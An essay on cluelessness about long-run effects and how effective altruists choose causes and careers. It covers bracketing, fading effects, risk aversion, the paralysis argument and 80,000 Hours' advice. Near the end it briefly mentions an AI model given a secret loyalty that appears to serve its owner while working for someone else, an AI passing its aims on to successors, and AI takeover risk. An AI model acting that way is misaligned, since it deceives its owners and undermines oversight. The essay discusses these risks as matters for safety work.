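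They are particularly worried about decisions to gather information. Someone who sets aside the distant future because they are clueless about it may see no reason to study it, and so remain clueless. Someone who acts on best guesses will make more mistakes but may learn from them. This gap in the theory matters more than the circles do for a funder choosing between nets and research into which AI projects help.

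### People, places or moral views

So far we have been choosing which people to include or set aside, but actions also change who is born. Suppose one donation leads to a future with a billion happy people and another leads to a future with a billion different happy people. If we count not existing as zero, each person is better off under the donation that leads to their existence. We can't compare the two groups, because we don't know how likely either future is. With large groups on both sides, top-down bracketing gives no answer, so the simple argument for nets fails.

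The approach works better if its units are regions of space and time. A field in the year 2500 might contain a happy person whichever donation we make. We have no idea which donation makes that more likely, so we set the field aside, along with nearly every other region in the distant future. We still count the village that receives the nets this year. Philosophers already use regions like these to compare worlds with infinitely many people.

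The problem is that the people in a field in the year 2500 matter morally, rather than the field itself. Clifton thinks we may have to choose between units that matter morally and units that lead to sensible advice. He is open to regions being the best we can do, but the choice worries him.

Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends both the use of people as the units and the bottom-up version that Kollin and colleagues rejected. The pseudonymous essay shared second place in the Forum's competition, according to *Results*. It starts from what each person would say about our choice. In the first coin example, Ann has a clear complaint about B, while Ben and Cara have none about either option. On this view, it is fair to go by Ann's complaint even though B has the larger total. That may appeal to people who care about helping individuals, but those who came to bracketing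 to do the most good will find it hard to give up a guaranteed 9 units of welfare.

A reader, Toby, tested this approach with a case in which you can have a tasty snack now, but doing so leaves broken glass in the ground that will probably injure someone badly in about a hundred years. Having the snack also slightly changes the chance of a long dictatorship, and you don't know in which direction. The dictatorship could affect the injured person's life far more than the glass, so you are clueless about whether the act is better or worse for them overall, and you leave them out of the decision. You still count yourself, because you will be dead by then and the snack is the only effect on you. Under this approach, you should therefore have the snack.

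The essay's author replied that we have other reasons not to injure people, whatever the total effect on their lives. That is true, but it means bracketing gets the right answer here only when combined with another moral principle. Using shorter units, such as moments in a person's life, might also let bracketing count the injury. The author was open to that, and Kollin and colleagues also mention short episodes of a life as possible units. Shorter units would help with the snack as well, since few of us can say whether one snack will improve our whole lives.

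DiGiovanni has proposed instead setting aside moral views that leave open whether an act is good or bad. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to an impartial view on which the value of kicking a puppy could be anywhere from −100 to +100, and 10% to ordinary conscience, on which it is −10. The weighted total runs from −91 to +89, so it doesn't settle whether the kick is bad, even though conscience does. DiGiovanni would leave out the impartial view and follow conscience.

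This avoids choosing between people and regions, but it raises the same kind of question about what counts as a separate view. It also doesn't lead directly to nets or animals. Someone who includes a view with precise probabilities might still put the distant future first, because so much is at stake on that view. DiGiovanni takes this possibility seriously, but for now he leans towards near-term causes because he thinks the views that favour them rest on stronger reasons.

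### If distant effects fade

Another possible defence of small-scope causes needs no new decision rule. The effects of most actions may fade, so that the distant future hardly changes the total. Grilo takes this view and thinks that effects in roughly the first century determine the result. If he is right, we can add up all the effects in the ordinary way, and the answer will depend on those we have some hope of foreseeing.

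Suppose an action makes the same difference every year, except that each year a fraction r of what remains disappears. The share of the total effect that falls within the first T years is

1 − (1 − r)^T.

| Effect that disappears each year | Share of the total in the first 100 years |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10% |

Grilo's position is therefore reasonable if effects fade by a few per cent a year, but not if they fade by a tenth of one per cent.

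Greaves's example of helping an old lady across the road doesn't count against this defence. The later effects of helping her persist, but they cancel out in expectation, and the defence concerns only expected effects.

Effects that might become permanent are harder to judge. Suppose an action's effect has a 99.9% chance of fading by 5% a year, which makes it worth about 20 years of the initial effect, and a 0.1% chance of lasting for a million years. The first possibility contributes about 20 years to the expected total and the second contributes 1,000 years, so 98% of the expected value comes from something that almost certainly won't happen. If we don't know whether the permanent effect would be good or bad, we don't know the sign of the total either.

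Christian Tarsney built a model on the same idea in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). In the model, an action tries to put the world into a lasting state, such as one where humanity survives, and every year there is some chance that an unrelated event cancels the difference it made. In one version, civilization spreads through space, so the number of people affected grows roughly with the cube of time. That growth can easily outweigh the chance of cancellation. If that chance is 1% a year, the first century accounts for 63% of the action's total expected effect without the growth, but only about 2% with it. Tarsney found that the case for working on the distant future holds up fairly well for someone who maximizes expected value, but that it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous outcomes.

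We can rely on fading only if we are confident that permanent effects are extremely unlikely or that they cancel out. Clifton doubts this, because even a very small change in the chance of a permanent outcome would affect huge numbers of future beings. Someone who brackets doesn't need that confidence, since they can accept that the distant effects may be vast and still set them aside.

The two defences also lead to different priorities. If ordinary effects fade, nets and animal reforms may have a fairly reliable sign, but that doesn't make them more important. Extinction is one of the few things that doesn't fade, so preventing it could still be worth far more. Some doubt about the sign also remains even within a century, because the soil animals in Grilo's shrimp calculation would be affected within a few years.

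## Aversion to risk and the duty not to harm

Expected value gives a harm of 100 and an equally likely benefit of 100 the same weight, however far ahead someone looks. Many people would still hesitate to take a bet with a 49% chance of making the world worse, even if they knew its expected value was positive. Some are cautious about risk in general, and others think that causing harm is worse than failing to help.

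### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory of rational caution called risk-weighted expected utility. The calculation starts from the worst outcome, since a person is sure to get at least that much. It then adds each improvement from one outcome to the next better one, multiplied by a weight. A function R, which can differ from person to person, sets the weight based on the probability p of doing at least as well as the better outcome. If R(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. If R(p) = p², every uncertain improvement gets a weight smaller than its probability.

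Take a bet with a 51% chance of +100 and a 49% chance of −100. Its expected value is +2, but for someone who squares probabilities it is worth

−100 + 0.51² × 200 ≈ −48.

This person would accept the bet only if p² were more than a half, which means a chance of success above about 71%.

Squaring is quite cautious, since it makes an even chance of 100 or nothing worth only 25. Rejecting a 51/49 bet takes far less caution. If R(p) = pᵏ, any k above about 1.03 is enough. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) describes a birdwatcher who would rather be sure of seeing 49 new species than have an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Her k is about 1.03, and few people would call her irrational. But only someone who would settle for 39 species or fewer for certain, rather than take the same gamble, would reject a 60/40 bet.

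### Caution about the world and caution about one's own record

That calculation gives doing nothing a value of exactly zero, so it measures the difference a person makes. Someone who cares about how the world turns out should apply the weights to the value of the whole world, which is uncertain whatever they do.

Suppose the world is worth 1,000 if humanity avoids a catastrophe and 0 if it doesn't, and each outcome is equally likely. A project has a 0.51% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.49% chance of causing one, so it raises the chance of safety from 50% to 50.02%. Someone who squares probabilities would value the world at 250 without the project and about 250.2 with it, so they should support it. If they apply the same weights to the difference they make, the project is worth about −9.75, and they should reject it.

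Risk aversion about how the world turns out is no reason to refuse a project that is only slightly more likely to help than to harm, when the harm at stake is a catastrophe that might happen anyway, because any net reduction in the catastrophe's probability is welcome. It does count against a project that could cause something worse than what it is meant to prevent, such as an s-risk.

In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) suggest that many donors believe they are being cautious about what happens to the world when they are being cautious about how much difference they make themselves. In one of their examples, a donor accepts that preventing extinction has the higher expected value but gives her $1,000 to global health. The chance that her money would decide whether humanity survives might be one in a trillion trillion, so spending it on preventing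 extinction would almost certainly achieve nothing. Her choice avoids that risk to her own record, but the world faces the danger of extinction whether or not she gives.

They show that this attitude can make a group do worse by its own standards. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does a small amount of harm. The risky project saves either four lives or none, with even odds, and if both men choose it, one is certain to save four and the other none. If the harm is equivalent to half a life, the safe project is worth 1.5. Someone who squares probabilities values the risky project at 0.5² × 4, or 1, so both men choose the safe project and the total is 3. If both had chosen the risky project, the total would have been 4 for certain.

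The same problem can arise with near-even projects. The two opposing campaigns over control of AI together can't do harm overall. But if each campaigner squares probabilities and considers only their own record, each values their 51/49 bet at −48 and decides not to campaign.

Risk aversion about the difference one makes can also mislead someone acting alone. Suppose that if you do nothing, a coin toss will produce a world of value 10 or 0. Option A raises these values to 20 and 10. Option B leaves the 10 unchanged but raises the 0 to 21. B is better for the world, because it gives an even chance of 10 or 21, while A gives an even chance of 10 or 20. But A is certain to add 10, while B may add nothing, so someone who is risk-averse about the difference they make prefers A.

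Greaves and her coauthors conclude that such preferences can't be purely benevolent, but they don't call them immoral. They suspect that many people want their own lives to have mattered. If that meaning was supposed to come from benevolence, they argue, it makes little sense to pursue it in a way that leaves the world worse off. Rio and Renzo could avoid their mistake by being cautious about the difference they make together, but then it is hard to see why the group should include only two people.

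The attitude also needs a baseline, and a career may not have one. A researcher who leaves AI safety will do something else, which will also have uncertain effects. *Better difference-making views* suggests, among other repairs to the attitude, no longer treating inaction as the default option. Without that default, it is much harder to say that staying in a job risks doing harm while leaving is safe.

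### How caution changes the ranking of causes

The research group Rethink Priorities built models of these attitudes in 2023 and applied them to real charities and some hypothetical projects. In the group's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, Laura Duffy compared existential-risk projects with malaria nets, road-safety laws and work on farmed hens and shrimp. One existential-risk project was risky, with higher expected value but less certainty about its sign, and the other was conservative, more likely to help and less likely to backfire. She modeled each project with effects lasting 100 to 1,000 years and again with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years.

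The table gives some of her scores, in powers of ten per $1,000. A score of 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit, and −5 means more than 100,000 units of harm. A score of 0 can mean a slight benefit or a slight harm. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | No risk aversion | Averse to making no difference or doing harm | Averse to the worst states of the world | Averse to the worst states and to uncertain probabilities |
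|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky existential-risk project, longer effects | 5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, longer effects | 4 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky existential-risk project, shorter effects | 3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative existential-risk project, shorter effects | 2 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns for hens | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp (hypothetical) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
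| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who fears the worst states of the world would rank the risky long-lasting project first, while someone who fears making no difference or doing harm would rank it last. In the model, mild caution of the second kind is enough to rule out all four existential-risk projects. For example, it rules them out for someone who would gamble on saving 1,000 people, rather than save 10 for certain, only if the gamble had at least a 3% chance of success. A risk-neutral person would need a 1% chance, and someone who squares probabilities would need 10%.

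That model counts a project's benefit only if the project prevents a catastrophe. Duffy built another that counts lowering the probability of catastrophe as a benefit, and adds caution about how uncertain the reduction is. In the second model, the conservative long-lasting project still scores 4 under strong caution, while the risky one falls from 3 to −5. For people working on AI, the practical difference between the two projects is how sure they can be that their work won't backfire.

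Caution also affects choices within a cause. Duffy estimated that the road-safety campaign had about a 24% chance of success and roughly the same expected value as nets. Low to moderate aversion to having no effect cut the campaign's value relative to nets by at least half.

Cage-free campaigns did well under nearly every attitude to risk. Duffy assumed that hens are about 90% likely to be sentient and that, if they are, their capacity for welfare averages 0.29 of a human's. If the range for that capacity were 0.01 to 0.04 instead, the campaigns would probably still beat nets, but by less than a factor of ten.

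The scores for nets and hens are steady partly because Duffy counted only first-order effects. In her models, the existential-risk projects could backfire, but nets could not speed up a dangerous technology and hen campaigns could not increase wild animal suffering. Many of her inputs were also guesses. Her results are useful to someone who has already decided to judge small-scope work by its direct effects, but they can't show that this work is safer when all its effects are included.

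Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund in May that uses a later model to divide donations between global health, animals and global catastrophic risks. The model scores each charity fund over six periods, the last beginning after 500 years, and under eight attitudes to risk, from plain expected value to a large extra weight on avoiding harm. It then combines several moral views using up to nine methods. Rethink Priorities argues that putting everything into one cause would require extreme confidence in one's judgements about morality, risk and the facts. It also points out that each extra dollar in a cause tends to achieve less than the one before. This gives even someone who isn't averse to risk a reason to spread donations, so the objections from Greaves and her coauthors don't apply to that argument.

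### Whether caution counts against preventing extinction

Pettigrew uses a model of four futures to show that caution about the world has an awkward consequence of its own. The futures are a billion very happy years for humanity, a billion miserable ones, a middling future, and extinction within a century. He values the happy future at 10¹⁹ and the miserable one at −10¹⁹. He gives extinction a probability of 1%, the happy future 1 in 100,000, and the miserable one 1 in 10 million. The middling future has nearly all the remaining probability.

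Suppose a donation lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 and makes the other three futures proportionally more likely. Its expected value is about a billion years of very happy life, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one.

For someone with k = 1.5, the donation does harm. This person would accept 35 of the birdwatcher's species for certain in place of an even chance of 100, which Pettigrew calls moderate caution. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million. The weight on the miserable one rises from 1 in 10 million to about 1 in 6.7 million, so misery counts for more than happiness. On Pettigrew's figures, once k is above about 1.41, his theory ranks a donation that makes extinction more likely above doing nothing, and doing nothing above preventing extinction.

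Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction. With k = 1.5, the result holds whatever the probability of extinction, but it depends more on what counts as good. If art, knowledge and the like make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, preventing extinction is again the better choice. With k = 1.6, even making that future eight times as valuable doesn't change the result.

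He then argues that the result may apply even to people who aren't cautious themselves. In his example, a climber leads seven others, all roped together, towards a stretch where a fall would injure everyone. Three of the eight would rather turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests giving extra weight to the more cautious members of a group when a decision could harm them. Most people are cautious, and future people probably will be too, so anyone deciding on their behalf should be cautious.

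Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case differently. They think the natural explanation is that the leader should not impose a serious risk of harm on people who haven't agreed to it. This also fits cases that Pettigrew's explanation handles badly. For example, a surgeon may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

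They also point out that our choices can affect how cautious future people are. Suppose a couple can have a child now, who will have either a wonderful or a miserable life and will grow up cautious, or a different child later, who will have a satisfactory life and grow up bold. Whichever child they have, they will have chosen wrongly by that child's standards, because caution favours waiting and boldness favours having the child now. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen argues that nobody has found an acceptable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when the choice also affects who will exist.

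Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also reply, more practically, that someone who fears a miserable future can work against its likely causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. However cautious one is, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making a good future more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. Like DiGiovanni, they warn that trying to cause extinction could leave survivors worse off.

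The theory also gives strange advice about waiting. In another example, two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias and will otherwise both become dystopias. If humanity waits before ending its own civilization, it has an even chance of being able to end the other planet's civilization too. With squared probabilities, ending ours at once scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5, although waiting only adds the chance to avoid a gamble that the theory rejects. Waiting scores lower because the new middle outcome, in which both civilizations end, takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst. Philosophers already knew that the theory can recommend turning down free information, which is a serious drawback when the main problem is not knowing the sign.

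Pettigrew's argument therefore gives a cautious person a good reason to care about how the future goes, not just how long it lasts. It gives them a much weaker reason to oppose preventing extinction, because that conclusion depends on the exact shape of the risk function R and on the assumption that a donation raises the chances of utopia and misery in fixed proportion.

### The paralysis argument

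Many people who reject consequentialism, the view that only consequences matter, accept a constraint against doing harm. *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh 2023) defines this to mean that, other things being equal, the reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against merely allowing it. For example, pushing someone into a lake to drown is worse than failing to pull them out.

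*The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) combines this with the distant effects of ordinary acts. Driving to the shop, like helping an old lady across the road, changes who is born, and some of those people will hurt others. The driver doesn't know who the victims will be, but there will almost certainly be many.

For a consequentialist, the unknown harms and benefits cancel out in expectation, unless harms that one causes weigh more. Suppose helping the old lady has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the direct benefit to her, and on average half are good and half bad. If each harm counts for 1% more than a benefit of the same size, helping her is worth 1 + 5,000 − 5,050 = −49. Staying at home changes the future too, but on this view the person at home only allows what follows, so the extra weight doesn't apply. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything people do,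 so it implies that they should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd. They think the most promising response is to accept a demanding duty to benefit the long-run future. People who accept a constraint against harm usually allow exceptions when enough is at stake. *Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* gives the example of killing one person to save billions. If someone's actions can be expected to do enough good for future people, that good might justify the harms those actions also cause.

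This solution is least available to people who are unsure whether their work helps or harms. Suppose causing a harm counts c times as much as providing an equal benefit. A project with a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing equal harm is then acceptable only if 0.51 is greater than 0.49c, so c must be below about 1.04. At 60/40, the limit rises to 1.5. Someone who accepts Karnofsky's 51/49 odds and thinks causing harm is even 5% worse than failing to help can't justify the work by its effect on the future.

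The alternative is to change the constraint so that it forbids raising anyone's risk of serious harm without good reason. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the argument stresses that, under the original constraint, it doesn't help to point out that harms are equally likely whether one acts or not, because the objection is to doing harm. The revised constraint would allow driving to the shop, which is as likely to spare any given future person as to injure them. It would still forbid dumping poison in a river, even if nobody could name the victims, because that raises the risk for everyone downstream. This version gives up the idea that all the harm we cause counts against us, but it keeps most of what makes the constraint plausible.

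### Duties that don't depend on the total

The duty not to harm can guide someone who has no idea whether their work is good overall. They need to know whom they are putting at risk, how seriously, and whether those people agreed. The AI companies whose tests spilled into other organizations' systems could have asked these questions beforehand. A company can owe outsiders a secure sandbox even if nobody knows whether safety evaluations do more good than harm in the long run. For the same reason, a researcher should not release a dangerous method merely because its total effect might be positive.

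Honesty is another duty that people can follow without forecasting their project's effects. A fundraiser knows whether they believe what they are telling a donor, and if they think the project's odds of doing good rather than harm are 51/49, they can say so. People usually excuse a useful lie by saying that it does more good than harm, but those who can't tell whether their project does good have a weak claim to that excuse. Someone who maximizes expected value could still use it if the stakes, S, were large enough, because an expected benefit of 0.02S can exceed any fixed harm assigned to the lie. They could rule out the lie only by treating honesty as more than just another term in the calculation. Much the same is true of keeping promises and confidences.

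These duties rule out some ways of working but leave most of the choice open. An honest and careful person could still distribute bed nets, campaign for better treatment of hens or study alignment. The duty not to impose serious risks is harder to apply to building advanced AI, which many of the people involved think might kill everyone. Nobody has asked the public to agree to that risk. A developer might answer that their company lowers the risk by displacing a more careless one, but that depends on a disputed forecast about the race between companies.

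## How researchers have chosen their work in response

In January 2025, Jesse Clifton resigned as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk. Clifton (2025) explained that over the previous year or so he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether work on s-risks increases or reduces total suffering. He thought the same was plausibly true of attempts to increase total welfare. He had considered reducing s-risks the most important thing in the world for six years, and he wrote that his conclusion came with "no small sense of loss".

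He planned to split his time between the Center, where he would help with the handover, and the funder Polaris Ventures, where he would lead animal welfare grantmaking and help with AI-related grants. Polaris had not changed its own mind about cluelessness, but it was starting a small animal programme for worldview diversification, which means dividing resources among causes that look best on different views of morality and the facts.

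Clifton thought his moral views as a whole were more likely to favor animal welfare than his old work, but he wasn't confident that animal welfare escapes the problem. When a reader asked for his reasons, he said he gave some weight to bracketing, which probably implies focusing on near-term effects, and that animal work seemed best for those. He also planned to keep contributing to the s-risk community and still wanted its members to succeed by their own standards.

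The Center's three conceptual researchers, including Anthony DiGiovanni, had come to a similar view, but the rest of the staff and the board had not. Close study of the arguments may tend to persuade people, but the three also talked to each other every week and may have persuaded one another.

### The Center after Clifton

Tristan Cook and Mia Taylor took over from Clifton. They wrote that they took the arguments seriously and were probably unaware of many important considerations. They also pointed out that the outcomes they want to prevent are unlikely, a difficulty that is particularly severe for s-risks. Suppose an s-risk has a 1% chance of happening and a project removes a tenth of it, or 0.1 percentage points. A side effect that adds 0.2 points to the risk would make the project harmful. If the risk were 20%, removing a tenth of it would gain 2 points, and the same side effect would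 cancel only a tenth of that gain.

Cook and Taylor nevertheless remained convinced that the Center should keep its mission. They didn't explain in their statement why they thought the sign was clear enough to continue, but they promised to reconsider the Center's strategy in light of the arguments and recent advances in AI.

Taylor left the Center at the end of August 2025 to become a researcher at Forethought. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) wrote that she expected to do more good working on other longtermist priorities, largely because her ethical views differed from the Center's. She does not hold suffering-focused ethics, which gives priority to reducing suffering. Since she moved to another organization that tries to influence the distant future, her departure is not evidence that she had come to share Clifton's doubts.

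Meanwhile the Center had begun to research the sign of its own work. This research, which it calls "strategic readiness", aims to work out which interventions reduce s-risks and when to use them, and is meant to guide its other projects. One of those projects studies how training can give an AI system lasting bad traits such as spite. Knowing which kinds of training make a system spiteful could help developers avoid them, but it could also help someone who wanted a spiteful system.

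Another project concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how parties bargain that leave none of them worse off than under their original approach. The Center on Long-Term Risk reported that it had been studying when attempts to promote these changes might undermine them, though the changes themselves sound hard to object to. It also planned to look for real-world signs of when it was safe to act.

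In December, *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (Cook, 2025) asked donors for $400,000, partly to hire one more researcher on strategic readiness and one to three on the traits of AI systems. Much of the work on strategic readiness is unpublished, so outsiders can't judge whether it has improved the Center on Long-Term Risk's choices. The Center was still active in the summer of 2026, when it published an update on its research in the first half of the year.

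### Karnofsky's reasons for staying in AI

Holden Karnofsky has stayed in AI, although he thinks his work has close to even odds of doing good. He told 80,000 Hours that AI is probably the most important cause and the one with the highest return on effort, though he is less sure of this than most people in the field. He doesn't think AI is better than other causes by "orders and orders of magnitude", and he dislikes the attitude that every other cause is a rounding error.

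He also thinks that doing anything well helps people do other things well. For example, he thinks GiveWell's success helped AI safety, although people had told him that nobody who understood AI would work there or give to the charities it recommended. This is one example, chosen by the person who made the decision. Nobody has counted the successful charities that did nothing for AI safety, so we don't know how often such benefits occur.

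Karnofsky gives a lot of weight to personal fit, meaning how well a job suits someone's abilities and temperament. He thinks that if he were going to be miserable working on AI and happy working on another cause, the other cause would probably be the better choice. He recommends this as a general policy, partly because it is probably good for people who care about these problems to spread out a little. The policy also makes sense because estimates of impact are so unreliable. A person may never learn whether their job improved the distant future, but they can find out within a few months whether they are good at it and enjoy it.

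He still called it "insane" for someone who is worried about AI not to have tried to find a job in the field, though he added that they don't have to take one if nothing fits.

Other people have moved in the same direction. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* describes how a researcher who had written about AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers went to work for a company that builds advanced AI.

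### Why Clifton and Karnofsky disagree

Karnofsky and Clifton agree that anyone who feels confident of improving the distant future is mistaken, but they disagree about what to do with a very weak judgement. Karnofsky will act on odds slightly above 50%. Clifton thinks we can't tell from the evidence whether the odds are above or below 50%. If the reasonable range is 45% to 57%, a person with Karnofsky's attitude can take 51% as their best guess and act on it, but a person with Clifton's has no impartial reason to do so.

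The researchers also differ in how far they trust philosophy. Karnofsky said he generally doesn't believe what philosophers come up with, because the discipline has a poor track record and thought experiments can fool us. Clifton changed jobs largely because of a philosophical argument. People who share Karnofsky's distrust can decline to reorganize their lives around the argument for cluelessness even if they find no mistake in it. But longtermism is a philosophical argument too, so they should be equally wary of it. Karnofsky is wary of it to some extent. He thinks it takes a "brittle and rigid philosophical framework" to compare AI with global poverty or animal welfare on a single scale.

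Clifton's old job and Karnofsky's job also concern different dangers. Karnofsky works to prevent a catastrophe that he thinks could easily happen in the next few decades and could kill people who are alive now. An s-risk is a less likely disaster, and most of its victims would probably live in the distant future. Someone who brackets the distant future therefore loses most of the reason to do s-risk research but may still have some reason to work on AI safety. They could agree with Clifton about his old job and still take one like Karnofsky's.

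Money could have influenced Karnofsky's choice, given his family's stake in Anthropic. Clifton gave up the leadership of an organization he loved, so self-interest doesn't explain his choice well. Giving up that role is a reason to believe he was sincere, but it doesn't make his argument stronger.

### Second thoughts after two years in AI safety

*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, which appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum by March 2025, describes a less complete change of mind. After two years of working only on AI safety, the author, whom readers call Johan, was no longer certain that the work was good and saw good reasons to think that reducing existential risk might be harmful.

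Johan worried about how quickly good intentions can go wrong. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on, and Johan thinks this may have raised the risk of extinction by helping to build a company with unclear aims. He also worried that if humanity survives and takes factory farming into space, the suffering could be astronomical. He thought that even a 10% chance of this, together with some weight on views that prioritize suffering, was enough to doubt whether existential-risk work does more good than harm.

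Johan recommended dividing effort among several causes and moral views, but didn't tell people to leave AI safety. A person could divide their effort through a "meta" career, such as research into which causes matter most, or by earning to give (taking a well-paid job and donating much of the income). They could also specialize in one cause and rely on the wider community to cover the others. Johan didn't find one option clearly best, but saw a strong argument for earning to give, because AI may soon do most intellectual work better than people, and money might then achieve more than labour. However, if that AI is safe and very capable, it may leave few problems for donors to solve.

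A commenter called Jim noticed that the post sometimes treated AI safety as slightly more likely to help than harm, and sometimes said that nobody can tell. Jim argued that only the first view supports giving AI safety a share of one's effort, because someone who has no idea whether a cause does good has no reason to include it. Johan accepted the point and admitted to feeling clueless about AI safety. Cluelessness would mean giving it no weight, even as one part of a community's efforts. Johan now leaned towards work with short chains of cause and effect, such as caring for family or local animals.

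Another commenter thought it would be an extreme coincidence if doing nothing were the best policy when so much is at stake. The commenter asked why, if reducing extinction risk might be bad, we shouldn't try to increase it. This is a good question for someone who says the expected effect is exactly zero. But someone who is clueless about the effect has no grounds for pushing in either direction, and still has the ordinary moral reasons against trying to get people killed.

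A third commenter suspected Johan of taking comfort in uncertainty, and asked what the point of other good work would be if the world ended in a few years. The commenter admitted that such work would still do some good before then. A child who recovers from malaria gains those years, and a hen that leaves her cage has a better life in the meantime.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

When 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on AI, it acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. Its page *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* says the organization has helped over 1,000 people shift their careers towards reducing these risks. The page urges most of its readers to seriously consider dropping what they are doing to work on AI, but it accepts that some should not, because they are a much better fit for another problem, have too little freedom to change careers,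 or are seriously concerned about the "definitely huge" uncertainty over how to help.

80,000 Hours' *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, first published in 2018, rates causes by how easily a newcomer can damage them. It describes global health as relatively safe, because the field is large and established and can often measure its success. It says AI policy and strategy might be the riskiest field it recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, success is hard to measure, and a central aim is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict.

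The article lists six ways to set a cause back. People can make mistakes through inexperience, harm the field's reputation, take money and staff from better projects, discourage others from starting something similar, commit the field to a poor strategy, or make it harder to coordinate. It gives an example from its publisher's early days, when the organization promoted earning to give because this brought easy publicity. The organization wasn't confident that earning to give was the best option, and years later many people still thought it was the top recommendation.

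Its simplest precaution is to rule out any option that might have a very large downside. For people who can't do that, it recommends gaining expertise before taking on a hard project, consulting others in the field, and avoiding steps that are difficult to reverse. The advice is sensible, but the article explicitly leaves out bad luck and the possibility that solving the problem is itself bad. These are much of the reason Karnofsky's odds are so close to even, so someone can take every precaution and still not know the sign of their work.

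80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, first published in 2017, covers jobs that clearly hurt someone. It advises against careers that directly cause serious harm, even if the benefits seem greater. It warns that people who see huge benefits have probably overestimated them, and that a similar but harmless job is often almost as good. The article allows exceptions. Its rough rule is that benefits about 100 times as large as the harm can justify almost any job, and that benefits two to five times as large may be enough if the harm is only a side effect.

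Projects with near-even odds of doing good or harm fall well short of those ratios. If the possible gains and losses are equal, the ratio is about 1.04 at 51/49 odds and 1.5 at 60/40. A project needs a 67% chance of doing good to reach a ratio of 2, and an 83% chance to reach 5. Applying the rule to all safety research would be too strict, since 80,000 Hours wrote it for jobs with foreseeable victims. The rule is more relevant to someone whose job is to make AI systems more powerful.

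80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers "it's complicated". Its rule of thumb is to avoid work that mainly speeds up progress towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. 80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at the leading companies do this, including many in marketing and design. The exceptions are jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risks, such as alignment research and information security. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research lowers the risk overall even when it also speeds up AI, but notes that people disagree strongly about which research does so.

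80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument, which applicants sometimes make, that taking a harmful job doesn't matter because someone else would do it anyway. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the runner-up, so if the work is harmful, they would probably do more harm. If the runner-up would have 90% as much effect, taking the job adds only a tenth of the job's total effect, but that tenth has the same sign as the total.

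Someone might plan to join a company and leave if the work starts to look harmful. The article warns that colleagues can change a person's views without good arguments, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial pressure to stop departing employees from criticizing it. Someone with this plan would therefore do well to write down beforehand what would count as harmful, and to show the list to a friend outside the company.

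80,000 Hours in 2026 began addressing people who already work at AI companies. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that their influence may soon disappear. The examples include two people who left OpenAI. Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. Both had influential careers after leaving, but 80,000 Hours chose them as success stories because it wants readers to follow their example.

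### Five policies and their weaknesses

Anyone who accepts the bet, as Karnofsky has, needs a better than even chance of doing good, and probably won't learn during their career whether they have it. A researcher with a 49% chance will publish the same kinds of papers and win the same kinds of grants as one with a 51% chance. Researchers can at least watch for harm over the next few decades, when their work may be more likely to do good and mistakes are easier to see.

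Moving to a cause with a smaller scope, as Clifton partly did, gives much better evidence of success. But as he admitted, the sign is clear only if we leave out effects on wild animals and distant generations, and we need a reason for leaving them out. Someone who moves may also give up a great deal if their old work was slightly more likely to do good than harm.

A third policy is to look for projects that lower several risks at once. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that some work reduces both the risk of an AI takeover and the risk that the wrong people take over. Protecting AI models against sabotage is a good candidate. An attacker might give a model a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve its owner while working for someone else. The same security measures could stop the attack whether it comes from a person planning a coup or from an AI system trying to pass its aims on to the successors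 it helps to build.

The earlier condition for a licensing law, m > w × h, shows why this is attractive. Here h is how much the law raises the risk of a human seizure of power. A project that lowers that risk has a negative h, so it passes the test however bad we think a human takeover would be.

Even this example may have a drawback. Wiblin mentioned an argument that countries might hold back from an AI arms race if each feared that the other had sabotaged its systems. Better protection would then remove a reason for restraint. Karnofsky thought they might just as easily race ahead and hope for the best. The policy protects only against the dangers that someone has listed, and projects that still look good may be harder to find as the list grows.

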